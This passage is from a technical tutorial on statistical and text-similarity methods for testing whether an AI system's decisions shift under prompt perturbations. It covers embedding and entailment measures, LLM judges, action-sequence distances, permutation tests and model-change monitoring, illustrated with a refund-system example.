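| "eligible for a refund" | No | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| "we cannot return your money" | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
| "we will return your money" | No | 0 | 1.00 |

Word F1 ranks the reversed decision closest, and edit distance scores it the same as a harmless one-word change. Each measure scores the last two replies the same. The problem grows with length. Adding one "not" to a 100-word letter leaves a word F1 of 0.995. Word F1 also ignores word order, so "refund the boots, not the bag" and "refund the bag, not the boots" have an F1 of 1 with each other.

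Overlap measures do work where wording is the thing that matters, such as a legal notice that the shop must reproduce word for word.

### Embedding similarity

Testers usually compare the embeddings of two texts, the lists of numbers a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (sum of a × b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction, and testers often use 1 minus the cosine as a distance. Because embeddings place "money back" near "refund", this distance can be small even when a restatement shares no words with the original. Embeddings are known to handle negation poorly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this "negation blindness" and attributes it partly to researchers' usual definition of similarity, which mostly rewards shared topic, as in "The horse is white"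 and "The horse is not white".

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a 44-word sentence about university grants with a copy in which "may be available" has become "may very well be available". The cosine similarity of their SONAR embeddings is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 after one of the sentences is negated. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports a similar case from grading answers. With the embedding model GTE-large, the negated reference answer was closer to the reference answer than any other sentence except the language model's own conclusion. A grader relying on this similarity could easily have accepted the opposite of the right answer.

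These are single examples, and a larger audit, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), complicates the explanation. It examines thresholds on cosine similarity in agent systems. People usually reverse a statement by inserting or swapping a word, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In the audit's natural examples, word overlap with the original (shared words divided by all distinct words in the pair) was about 72% for a reversal and 6% for a faithful restatement. The reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. When a factorial design varied word overlap and agreement in meaning separately, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

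Embeddings do register negation, but the number of changed words usually affects similarity more. Sensitivity to negation is therefore of limited help to testers, because real replies vary in how many words they share. The risk of missing a reversed decision is greatest when a system writes from a template, where a refusal and an approval may differ by one word. If the system writes freely, its refusals and approvals differ in many words, and embeddings may separate them well. A statistical test applied to these similarities, such as the one by Rauba and colleagues, can detect only the changes that the embedding registers.

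### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Researchers train models to sort pairs of texts into entailment, contradiction or neither. Two replies count as equivalent if each entails the other. This method is designed to distinguish replies such as "eligible for a refund" and "not eligible for a refund", which contradict each other but which word overlap rates as similar because they share most of their words.

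A tester can report the share of pairs that are equivalent, or group equivalent replies and measure how spread out the groups are. The second option is called semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all groups)

Here p is a group's share of the replies. If the grouping recovers the refund system's three decisions, the clean runs have an entropy of 1.16 bits and the loyalty runs 1.57. Entropy measures the spread within one condition, so it can miss a shift between conditions. If a remark turned 14 refusals and 2 full refunds into 2 refusals and 14 full refunds, the entropy would stay at 1.16 bits. To measure a shift, the tester should group the replies from both conditions together and compare the shares, for example with the total variation distance.

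Requiring entailment in both directions separates replies that differ only in detail, such as a refusal with a reason and the same refusal without one. "Not eligible for a refund because the order is 33 days old" entails "not eligible for a refund", but the reverse does not hold. The tester could instead require only that the replies do not contradict each other, but then "we have received your message" would match every decision. Grouping also depends on the order of comparison. A short refusal might match two longer ones that do not match each other, and whether all three are grouped together then depends on which reply the software uses to represent the group.

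When replies are short, the tester has to give the entailment model the question along with each reply. "Yes" means the customer can have a refund if the question was "Can I have a refund?" but not if it was "Is it too late for a refund?"

### A language model as judge

A judge model receives the two replies, usually with the customer's message and written instructions, and returns a verdict such as "same decision" or a score. If instructed to, it can take the shop's policy into account and ignore a difference in the reason given. Its results depend on those instructions, and the judge has the same instability that the tester is trying to measure.

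Hassell and colleagues found that the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 4.0% of its verdicts on one task when they repeated the same test. Razdan and Balamurugan report that the model that scored their 960 responses for coherence occasionally gave different scores to identical inputs. Of the 480 pairs of responses they compared, 195 had identical text, so any difference in score within those pairs was noise from the judge.

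The size of this noise affects the result in two ways. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 4% of pairs, whether the true answer is "same" or "different". Then:

measured disagreement = true disagreement + 0.04 × (1 − 2 × true disagreement)

If a very stable system changes its decision in 5% of cases, the rate measured with the judge is 8.6%. For the unstable refund system, the true disagreement rates of 46% between clean runs and 63% between clean and loyalty runs would be measured as 46.3% and 62.0%, shrinking the effect from 17 points to about 15.6. Judge noise can create an apparent effect on easy items and hide part of a real one on borderline items.

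Two judges can rank responses similarly and still disagree about the effects being measured. On a subset of 240 responses, Razdan and Balamurugan's two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.891, yet some of the measured effects changed direction depending on the judge. The average effects in the main study ranged from −4.75 to 5.25 points on a 100-point scale, and judges who agree on which responses score 10 and which score 90 can still disagree about a difference of three points.

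When the possible decisions are known, the tester can ask the judge to label each reply separately as a refusal, a partial refund, a full refund or none of these. Labelling 20 clean and 20 loyalty replies takes 40 judgements, while comparing every clean reply with every loyalty reply takes 400. A person can also check a label against the reply in seconds. Open-ended text still requires pairwise judging, in which the tester should present some pairs in both orders and include some pairs of identical replies.

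### Turning a similarity into a verdict

Before reporting that a system is consistent in 85% of cases, a tester has to decide what kind and degree of similarity counts as consistent. Perrier and Bennett's consistency score depends on a distance threshold, and they let the user choose both the distance and the threshold. The options they suggest range from matching strings to detecting contradictions, and these can give opposite results for the same replies.

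For some measures, no threshold separates harmless edits from changes in meaning. On the grant sentences, the harmless edit had a cosine similarity of 0.96 and the pair with a negation had 0.98, so any threshold that accepts the edit also accepts the negation. Word F1 has the same problem in the refund table, where "not eligible for any refund" scores 0.80 and "eligible for a refund" scores 0.89.

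A threshold also favours some writing styles. A refund system that fills in a template will pass a strict threshold even when its decisions reverse, while one that writes every reply afresh will fail it even when every reply is a refusal. A threshold set on one-line replies will be too lenient for long letters, where the decision is a smaller part of the text.

Dividing by the largest distance observed can also give misleading scores, though it seems to avoid choosing a threshold. Perrier and Bennett's persistence score compares an agent's descriptions of itself in successive sessions. It divides each distance by the largest distance between any two sessions and subtracts the result from 1. With only two sessions, the single distance is also the largest, so the score is about 0 however small the change was. With five sessions whose descriptions all differ by a trivial 0.01, the score is again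 about 0. If the description instead jumps by 0.80 once and otherwise changes by 0.01, three of the four steps score almost 1 and the average is 0.74, so an agent that changed its identity scores as much more persistent than one that changed a few words.

A better procedure is to label a few hundred pairs of real replies by hand as "same decision" or "different decision", then count how many same-decision pairs each possible distance threshold rejects and how many different-decision pairs it accepts. If no threshold keeps both errors low, the tester needs a different measure.

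### Checking a distance against people

People's judgement of whether two texts mean the same thing is the obvious standard for a text distance. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, collected such judgements on responses to 100 prompts. Half of the prompts were questions about short stories from the CoQA dataset, and half were real chatbot requests from the LMSYS dataset. Three small open models wrote ten responses to each prompt, giving 45 pairs per prompt. Each of the 2,976 participants rated the similarity of five pairs on a six-point scale. At least five people rated each distinct pair, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings before averaging.

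They then computed the rank correlation between these ratings and four automatic measures: BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore (which matches each word to its nearest counterpart by embedding) and the cosine similarity of embeddings from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). Over all pairs, the correlation was 0.74 for BLEU, 0.73 for ROUGE, 0.71 for BERTScore and 0.75 for USE. Sentence embeddings were hardly better than counting shared words, and no measure was best for every model and dataset.

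The overall figures hide a large drop on real requests. The rows below are in order of response length:

| Model and prompts | Average response, tokens | BLEU | ROUGE | BERTScore | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stories | 19 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Gemma, stories | 19 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma, real requests | 37 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Llama, real requests | 46 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
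| Mistral, stories | 49 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Mistral, real requests | 134 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Wu and colleagues suspect that the field's reliance on artificial test sets contributes to the drop, but they don't settle the cause. Length could also explain it, since Mistral's longer answers to the story questions have correlations as low as those for real requests. Six rows are too few to separate the two explanations. Either way, a distance that works for one-line answers may not work for letters to customers.

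Wu and colleagues average the similarity between each response and the other nine, then average over the ten responses to get one consistency score per prompt. At these levels of averaging, the best agreement with human ratings was about 0.8. Semantic entropy, computed with an entailment model, agreed less well than USE. A combination of 16 figures derived from the model's token probabilities agreed with the ratings about as well as USE (0.82 against 0.81). It needs no repeated sampling but requires access to those probabilities. They conclude that automatic measures are imperfect enough that testers should use human ratings more often.

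Such a correlation is weak evidence that a measure will work in a perturbation test. About a third of the 4,500 pairs were duplicates, including pairs of identical responses, which any measure gets right. Most of the remaining pairs probably differ in detail or emphasis, so if reversed decisions are rare, a measure could rank the pairs well and still miss every reversal. The rating scale comes from the same research on textual similarity whose definition *Semantic Adapter* criticises for rewarding shared topic, so human raters may have scored reversed decisions as partly similar because they were about the same thing.

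For a refund system, the question to put to human raters is narrower: "Would the customer get the same amount of money?"

### Checking a distance against edits with a known effect

A tester can also build pairs of responses whose correct order by distance is known in advance. The refund table above does this on a small scale, with one reply for each combination of high or low word overlap and same or opposite decision. A useful distance must put both refusals closer to the original refusal than either approval, whatever words they share.

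Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, applied the idea to whole collections of text. They took 500 passages from web pages, encyclopedia articles and Reddit posts and damaged them in nine ways, such as inserting a contradiction, reversing cause and effect, or shuffling sentences. As a control, they paraphrased the same passages without changing the claims. They measured the distance between each altered collection and a large set of human-written texts.

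Raw distances from different measures have different units, so the researchers standardise them. They repeatedly split human texts into two separate groups, compute the distance between the groups, and record the average μ₀ and the standard deviation σ₀. A measured distance s then becomes:

z = (s − μ₀) ÷ σ₀

This resembles the noise floor, but uses human texts instead of clean runs. A harmless paraphrase may also exceed it, so the researchers subtract the z of the most heavily rewritten paraphrases from the z of the damaged texts. They count a type of damage as detected only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for this difference is above zero.

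| Measure | Contradiction | Reversed cause | Harmless paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE with GPT-2 features | 27.6 | 23.1 | 27.3 |
| Fréchet distance with BERT features | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sentence embeddings (MiniLM) | −0.0 | −0.0 | −0.3 |
| CHORD with Qwen3.5-27B | 84.3 | 25.6 | 6.0 |

MAUVE, an established measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, reacts strongly to contradictions, but the last column shows that it reacts as strongly to harmless rewording. The measures in the next two rows barely react to either. CHORD, the researchers' own measure, gives each passage to a large language model with a prompt about the coherence and ordering of the passage's ideas, and uses the model's activations at the last token as the embedding.

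Most of the improvement comes from these embeddings, not from the formula that compares them. When Liu and colleagues combined CHORD's formula with GPT-2 features, it detected three of the nine types of damage, while MAUVE's formula with CHORD's features detected all nine. Replacing cosine with another formula is therefore unlikely to help a tester if the embedding does not represent the difference that matters. CHORD is also weaker with smaller models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the reversed cause scored 5.6 and the paraphrase scored 3.3.

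The standard deviation shrinks as the collections grow, so the same damage produces a larger z with more texts, and a z of 84 in one study cannot be compared with a z of 20 in another. CHORD also compares whole collections, so it could show that the loyalty replies as a group differ from the clean ones by more than paraphrasing explains, but not which customer received the wrong decision.

The clearest failure of text measures concerns what an agent sees and does. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, study language models that imitate an environment, such as a web shop, so that developers can test agents without the real one. They took 100 recorded steps and edited the text that the agent saw in two ways. One edit removed irrelevant content, such as products the agent did not need. The other removed the single item that the agent's next action depended on. A sound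 measure should find the first edit milder. The scores below are similarities, so a higher number means a milder change:

| Measure | Irrelevant content removed | Needed item removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word F1 | 0.803 | 0.961 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.803 | 0.961 |
| BERTScore | 0.859 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.466 | 0.824 |
| Same action chosen | 0.600 | 0.370 |
| Probability of the recorded action | 0.763 | 0.100 |

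Every text measure puts the two edits in the wrong order, because removing one product leaves almost all the words in place. The judge, GPT-4o, also gets the order wrong. It saw the original and edited text but not the agent's next action, so it could not know which product mattered. Word F1 can misorder edits to a customer letter in the same way. Cutting the six-word sentence that grants the refund from a 60-word letter leaves a word F1 of 0.95, while cutting 20 words of pleasantries leaves 0.80.

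The last two rows measure behaviour instead of text. For "same action chosen", an agent picks an action for the original text and for the edited text, and the score is the share of matches. The last row is the measure the researchers propose. A fixed model (Qwen3-8B) reads each version and assigns a probability to the action that the recorded agent took. The score falls as the difference between the two log-probabilities grows.

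Behavioural measures have a noise floor as well. When the researchers left the text unchanged, the agent chose the same action only 74% of the time. The 0.600 for irrelevant content is therefore a drop of 14 points from the noise floor, compared with 40 points from perfect agreement. The way a behavioural measure is calculated can also undo its advantage. When the researchers averaged the probability gap over several possible actions, the score was 0.210 for the harmless edit and 0.291 for the damaging one, which is the wrong order again.

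Huang and colleagues designed this test to support their own measure and compare only two edits in detail, but the text measures fail by a wide margin. Their work also shows that step-by-step similarity can guarantee little about whether a whole task succeeds. An earlier model that imitated the web shop reproduced 79% of the next pages word for word. Qwen3-8B, acting as a shopping agent, solved 29 of 200 tasks in the real shop. When the researchers replayed the actions it chose in the imitation in the real shop, only 10 of those 29 tasks succeeded.

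### Comparing action sequences

An agent's log lists its actions, such as searching for an order, reading the policy, issuing a refund and sending an email. Two runs can differ in which actions they contain and in the order of those actions, and a separate distance measures each kind of difference.

For the choice of actions, the tester counts how often each type occurs in a run, turns the counts into shares, and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two lists of shares. For the order, the tester uses edit distance with actions in place of characters:

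normalised edit distance = fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions ÷ number of actions in the longer run

Suppose a customer asks for a refund within the 30-day limit. One run goes search, read, refund, email, and another goes search, refund, read, email. Each action makes up a quarter of both runs, so the JSD is 0. Turning one run into the other takes two substitutions, and the longer run has four actions, so the normalised edit distance is 2/4 = 0.5. (Some versions of edit distance count a swap of neighbours as one edit, which would give 0.25, so the tester should name the version.)

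By the first measure these runs are identical. In the second run, however, the system pays the customer before it reads the policy, and on day 33 that habit would cost the shop money. The table compares four variants with search, read, refund, email:

| Other run | JSD, bits | Edit distance | Edit distance if order is ignored | Practical difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search, refund, read, email | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | Pays before checking |
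| search, read, email, refund | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | Email arrives slightly before the money |
| search, read, read, refund, email | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Reads the policy twice |
| search, read, email | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Never pays |

Neither edit distance nor JSD reflects how much two runs differ in practice. Edit distance is 0.50 for both a dangerous swap and an almost harmless one, and it is smaller for a run that leaves out the refund. JSD is slightly positive when the system reads twice and zero when it pays before checking. Both also ignore the details of an action. Refunds of £80 and £800 count as the same type, so two runs that differ only in the amount have a distance of 0 on every measure in the table.

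The results also depend on the action names in the log. If reading the order and reading the policy are both called "read", the measures cannot show whether the agent skipped one of them. If each database query has its own name, two runs that do the same work may appear to have nothing in common.

### Do agents repeat their actions or their order?

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, used both distances to measure how much agents vary across repeated runs with no perturbation. They ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files. The other was a set of 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. They averaged each distance over the ten pairs of runs per task and over all tasks, then subtracted the average from 1, so a score of 1 means there was no distance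 between any two runs of the same task.

The agents were substantially more consistent in which actions they chose than in the order they took them. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and attribute it to current agents' limited planning ability. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so for those models the variation does not come from random sampling.

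Part of this gap follows from the formulas. Suppose the longer of two runs has m actions and the edit distance is d. Then at least m − d actions match between the runs, so the two lists of shares overlap by at least (m − d)/m, and their total variation distance is at most d/m, the normalised edit distance. JSD, measured in bits, never exceeds the total variation distance, so it can't exceed the normalised edit distance either. The score for the choice of actions therefore can't be lower than the score for their order. Because this holds for any agents, only the size of the gap is evidence about the agents tested.

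A tester can separate the effect of order by calculating how many edits the runs would need if order did not matter. To do this, the tester counts the actions that only the first run contains and those that only the second contains, then divides the larger count by the length of the longer run. The fourth column of the table shows the result. Subtracting it from the ordinary edit distance leaves the part due to order, which is 0.50 for the run that pays before checking and 0 for the run that reads twice. Both numbers are on the same scale, so a tester can compare them directly, which is not possible with JSD and edit distance.

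Variation in the order of actions can make an agent's work harder to review and undo, even if the result is correct every time. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that sometimes writes tests first and sometimes last. But they also note that an agent that can take several routes may cope better when one is blocked, and suggest leaving these scores out of the total where such flexibility is welcome.

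For the refund system, the only ordering that matters is whether it reads the policy before issuing a refund. The tester can check this directly by counting the runs in which the refund comes first. If this happens in 0 of 20 clean runs and 5 of 20 loyalty runs, the loyalty remark has made the system skip its check, whatever the average edit distance is. This method only catches orderings that someone has already identified as dangerous. To find others, the tester can use a general distance to sort the runs by how far they are from the typical clean run, then read the most unusual ones by hand.

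## Testing whether a shift exceeds chance

The loyalty remark moved the refund system's decisions by 0.30 in total variation, twice the noise floor of about 0.15 for sets of twenty runs. But the noise floor is an average, and many pairs of clean sets differ by more. The tester therefore needs the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a distance of 0.30 or more. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

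### Reshuffling the replies

A permutation test calculates the p-value from the replies. If the remark has no effect, the labels "clean" and "loyalty" are arbitrary, and any other division of the forty replies into two sets of twenty was just as likely. The tester pools the replies, splits them at random into two new sets, measures the distance between the sets, and repeats this many times. The refund counts are small enough to check every possible division instead of sampling. A distance of 0.30 or more occurs in 17% of the divisions, so p = 0.17, and a shift of twice the noise floor could still be due to chance.

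Rauba and colleagues apply the same idea to written replies, in a procedure they call Distribution-Based Perturbation Analysis:

1. Sample k replies to the clean prompt and k replies to the perturbed prompt.
2. Embed every reply. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of clean replies, and of every clean reply with every perturbed reply. With k = 20, this gives 190 clean-to-clean similarities and 400 clean-to-perturbed similarities.
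3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between these two collections of similarities. This is the effect size.
4. Pool the 2k replies, split them at random into two groups of k, and recompute the divergence. Do this B times.
5. Calculate p = (1 + the number of reshuffles whose divergence is at least as large as the original one) ÷ (1 + B).

Reshuffling needs no new calls to the model. The tester has to reshuffle the replies rather than the similarities, because the similarities are not independent. With k = 20, each clean reply is used in 39 similarities, so one odd reply shifts all 39. Adding 1 to both counts keeps p above zero, so the smallest possible value with 999 reshuffles is 0.001.

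To test the procedure, Rauba and colleagues gave models a healthcare question that began with an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to leave the replies unchanged and four others (comedian, robot from the future, child, and reviewer for a machine-learning conference) to change them. None of the medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Of the other four, two had a significant effect on GPT-4 and three on GPT-3.5.

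The effect sizes are hard to interpret without the p-values. For GPT-4, the medical roles had effect sizes between 0.20 and 0.25 that were not significant, while the reviewer role had a significant effect size of 0.28. For Mistral-7B, a smaller open model, the reviewer role also had an effect size of 0.28, but it was not significant. Chance alone can produce an effect size above zero, so the tester should report the measured value beside the average over the reshuffles.

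### What a non-significant result leaves open

Rauba and colleagues interpret a non-significant result as "no detectable semantic shift" under the chosen similarity, not as proof that the two response distributions are the same. Even a shift that changes the embeddings can go undetected if the test has too few replies. On GPT-4, the child role scored 0.27, more than any medical role, but was not significant, although a model told to act as a child very likely answers a medical question differently. Prompt length also matters, as none of the eight roles had a significant effect when they lengthened the prompt to 800 or 900 tokens.

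A test that compares only clean-to-clean with clean-to-perturbed similarities can also miss a large shift. Suppose a system refuses half of the time and pays half of the time, and a remark makes it pay every time. Two clean runs match in 50% of cases, and so do a clean run and a perturbed run. If similarity is 1 for the same decision and 0 for different decisions, the two sets of similarities look alike and the test detects no change. Similarities between embeddings of real replies will seldom match so exactly, but the example shows why a test should also use the similarities among the perturbed replies, which are all 1 here.

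The choice of distance can also change the result. Rauba and colleagues repeated the role experiment with six measures. Three versions of the energy distance found a significant shift for all eight roles, Euclidean and Wasserstein distance found one for three (comedian, reviewer and child), and JSD found one for two (reviewer and child). All six measures gave the comedian, reviewer and child the largest shifts, but the significance decisions varied, although the researchers describe them as consistent. The embedding model also affected the result. Three roles had significant shifts with the model the researchers mostly used, and all eight did with each of three alternatives. The tester should therefore fix the measure and the embedding model before collecting any replies.

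### Energy distance

The energy distance uses all three sets of comparisons:

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between a clean and a perturbed reply) − (average distance between two clean replies) − (average distance between two perturbed replies)

If the distance is 0 for the same decision and 1 for different decisions, the averages are the disagreement rates. In the refund example, a clean run and a loyalty run disagree 63% of the time, two clean runs 46% and two loyalty runs 66%:

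2 × 0.63 − 0.46 − 0.66 = 0.14

For categories, the energy distance equals the sum of the squared differences between the shares, 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.14. The paraphrase gives 0.015. For the system that moves from paying half of the time to paying every time, the energy distance is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so it detects the shift that the other comparison missed.

The tester can also use distances that reflect the order of the answers. If we count the steps from refusal to partial refund to full refund, the energy distance is 0.26 for the loyalty shift and 0.18 for the milder, imagined shift (8 refusals, 10 partial refunds, 2 full refunds). If we ignore the order, the milder shift looks larger, at 0.18 against 0.14.

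These figures are calculated as if the observed shares were exact. With real samples, comparing each run with itself makes the replies within a condition look too similar. Leaving out those self-comparisons lowers the loyalty figure to 0.08 and the paraphrase figure to −0.04. A negative value means only that replies differ slightly more within the two sets than between them.

### Watching a model for changes

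Leshin and colleagues use the energy distance in Stability Monitor, a program that checks whether a model reached over the internet still behaves as it did before. It sends 800 short requests drawn from a fixed set of prompts and embeds the replies to form a "fingerprint". It compares two fingerprints by adding up the energy distances for each prompt. The permutation test reshuffles replies only within each prompt, because differences between the prompts would otherwise hide a change in the model. *Don't Change My View* (2025), which tests whether a change to a service's hidden instructions shifts its replies, reshuffles in the same way.

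Monitoring involves repeated tests, which make false alarms more likely. A program that tested every hour at the 0.05 level would raise at least one false alarm on 71% of days, if the tests were independent. Stability Monitor therefore converts its p-values into e-values and accumulates them. An e-value averages at most 1 when nothing has changed, so it reaches 20 by chance at most 5% of the time. With a suitable method of accumulation, this limit holds however often the tester checks the result. When the accumulated value passes a threshold, the program records a change and makes the newest fingerprint its baseline.

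Leshin and colleagues validated the program on models they ran themselves. They took hourly fingerprints and then changed one thing:

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Software that runs the model | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

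Detecting the small change in temperature took 18 × 800 = 14,400 requests. The program recorded one change per experiment, but the stable stretches before each change were only a few fingerprints long, so the experiments don't measure how often it raises false alarms over months. In everyday use there is rarely a known answer to check against. In December 2025, however, the program recorded a change at the provider Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed.

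Other tests differ mainly in the prompts they use. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares replies character by character, using a close relative of the energy distance, and found that 11 of 31 commercial copies of Llama models differed detectably from the reference version. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for prompts where the leading next tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change in the model can then change which token is most likely. It reports detection at one thirtieth of the cost of other methods that see only the replies. A borderline refund request is sensitive for the same reason, so it is useful for detecting a change but not for estimating how much a typical customer would notice.

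### How many runs

The chi-squared test gives a quick p-value for counts. If the loyalty remark had no effect, we would expect each condition to have half of the pooled total, or 11 refusals, 5 partial refunds and 4 full refunds. The test adds up (observed − expected)² ÷ expected over the six cells, which gives 4.04. Three categories and two conditions give two degrees of freedom, so p = 0.13. This is lower than the 0.17 from reshuffling because the test gives more weight to rare responses and its p-value is only approximate when counts are small.

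If the shares stayed the same while the number of runs grew, the p-values would be:

| Runs per condition | p for the loyalty remark | p for the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.00004 | 0.31 |
| 500 | below 10⁻²¹ | 0.003 |

The shift is the same size in every row, so p measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The observed shares also vary from one test to the next. If the shares in the refund table are the true probabilities, a test with twenty runs per condition gives a significant result only about four times in ten. The tester needs about 48 runs per condition for an 80% chance of one.

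Testing a more specific question takes fewer runs. If the tester suspects that loyalty makes the system more generous, the permutation test can use the difference in average generosity and count only reshuffles that favour the loyalty set. The same forty replies then give p = 0.037. This is valid if the tester chose the question before collecting the replies. Someone who runs all three tests and reports only the one with p = 0.037 has a false-alarm rate above 5%.

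### Comparing each request with itself

Testing whether a shift exceeds chance usually takes many requests, and the tester can compare the results for each request with and without the perturbation. Pairing results this way can reduce the number of requests needed. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, with both models in each pair answering the same questions. The formula for separate sets of questions typically required 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test.

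For two possible decisions, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It ignores the requests whose decision stayed the same and checks whether the others changed equally often in each direction. Suppose the loyalty remark flips 10 of 100 decisions between refusal and payment. If all ten go from refusal to payment, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.002. If five go each way, p = 1, although the flip rate is 10% in both cases. McNemar's test therefore detects a change in the share of refusals. Testing whether the system is unstable requires comparing the flip rate with the rate between two clean runs of the same requests.

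For each request, *Compared to What?* measures the distance between the answers to the original and edited prompts, then subtracts the distance between the answers to the original and a matched paraphrase. It uses a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero, given how much the differences vary between requests.

Flip rate, mutual information and the phi coefficient give one number for the whole set of items, so there is nothing to average. The researchers use the bootstrap for these:

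1. Draw as many items as the dataset holds, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the flip rate for the edits and for the paraphrases on the drawn items, and subtract.
3. Repeat 1,000 times. The share of repetitions in which the difference is zero or negative is the p-value, and the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval.

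Each item is drawn together with both its edit and its paraphrase. Drawing them separately would break the pairing and overstate the uncertainty of the result.

Kotawala's formula for the number of items gives the tester a way to plan. For an 80% chance of detecting a change δ at the 0.05 level, it is:

N = 7.85 × (variance of the change per item) ÷ δ²

If the remark flips 15% of requests towards payment and 5% towards refusal, δ is 0.10 and the variance is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, so the tester needs about 150 requests. Detecting half the change takes roughly four times as many requests.

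A difference can be statistically significant even when a benchmark has too few items to detect it reliably. On HellaSwag, a set of 10,042 sentence-completion questions, the models Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 percentage points. One version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054, so whether the gap is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the version used. Kotawala calculates that the benchmark has only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size reliably.

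### Runs are not items

Twenty runs on each of 30 refund requests make 600 runs, but they do not amount to 600 independent pieces of evidence about refund requests in general. Runs on the same request resemble one another. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how much: it is 0 if they are no more alike than runs on different requests, and 1 if they always agree. Treating R runs per item as independent makes a confidence interval for new items too narrow by a factor of

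√(1 + (R − 1) × ρ)

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 99 recent programming problems, which 16 models attempted five times each under two prompts. The median ρ was 0.744, which predicts a factor of 1.99, and the observed factor was 2.05. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, is the extreme case. At temperature zero its repeated runs were almost identical, so counting every run would have inflated the sample from 225 short scenarios to 6,750 runs and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. The paper instead analysed 225 shares, one per scenario.

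For conclusions about these 99 problems only, an interval from pooled runs is instead about twice as wide as it should be, because it counts lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random variation. The tester has to decide which claim the interval is for. Repeated runs of one customer's request can show whether loyalty affects that request. To test whether loyalty affects refund requests in general, the tester should compute the change for each of several requests and then test those changes.

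Zhou and colleagues also calculated that, for the median model, unlimited runs on the same problems would narrow the interval for new problems by at most 14%, because 80% of problems were either solved or failed on all five attempts. They ran most models at a temperature of 0.3. Repetition would help more at higher temperatures or with more borderline problems.

### Many perturbations at once

If a tester tries 20 harmless perturbations and tests each at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. Rauba and colleagues recommend it as the default and suggest sampling more replies to make up for the lost sensitivity. With the proportions in the refund table, the loyalty shift would need about 60 runs per condition instead of 30 to meet this threshold.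 The permutation test would also need at least 399 reshuffles, because with fewer its smallest possible p-value is above 0.0025.

Holm's method keeps the same protection but loses less sensitivity. It applies the full correction to the smallest p-value, divides the significance threshold by 19 for the next, and continues in this way until a p-value fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. That suits a first search through many perturbations, when the tester will retest any significant results.

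### Detectable and important shifts

With 500 runs per condition, even the paraphrase's small shift is significant. The tester therefore has to decide how large a shift matters and compare the confidence interval with that margin. Suppose the shop's owner cares about changes of 15 percentage points or more in the refusal rate:

| Comparison with clean runs | Fall in refusals, points | 95% interval | Conclusion |
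|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, 100 runs each | 30 | 17 to 43 | Detectable and important |
| Paraphrase, 1,000 runs each | 10 | 6 to 14 | Detectable but too small to matter |
| Paraphrase, 20 runs each | 10 | −19 to 39 | Undecided |

The result in the last row would be "not significant", but the data are compatible with a fall of 39 points. An interval supports the claim that the paraphrase does no important harm only if it lies entirely inside the margin.

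Whether a shift is significant also depends on how much the system's answers vary when the same question is repeated. In *Compared to What?*, swapping the patient's gender shifted two models' answers to one question by nearly the same amount, a JSD of about 0.02, but the shift was significant only for the larger model, whose answers varied less. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitors 189 live model services and records a change only if the shift is large both in absolute terms and relative to that service's past variation. Over more than four months it found 37 suspected changes, but without confirmation from the providers, it is unclear how many were real.

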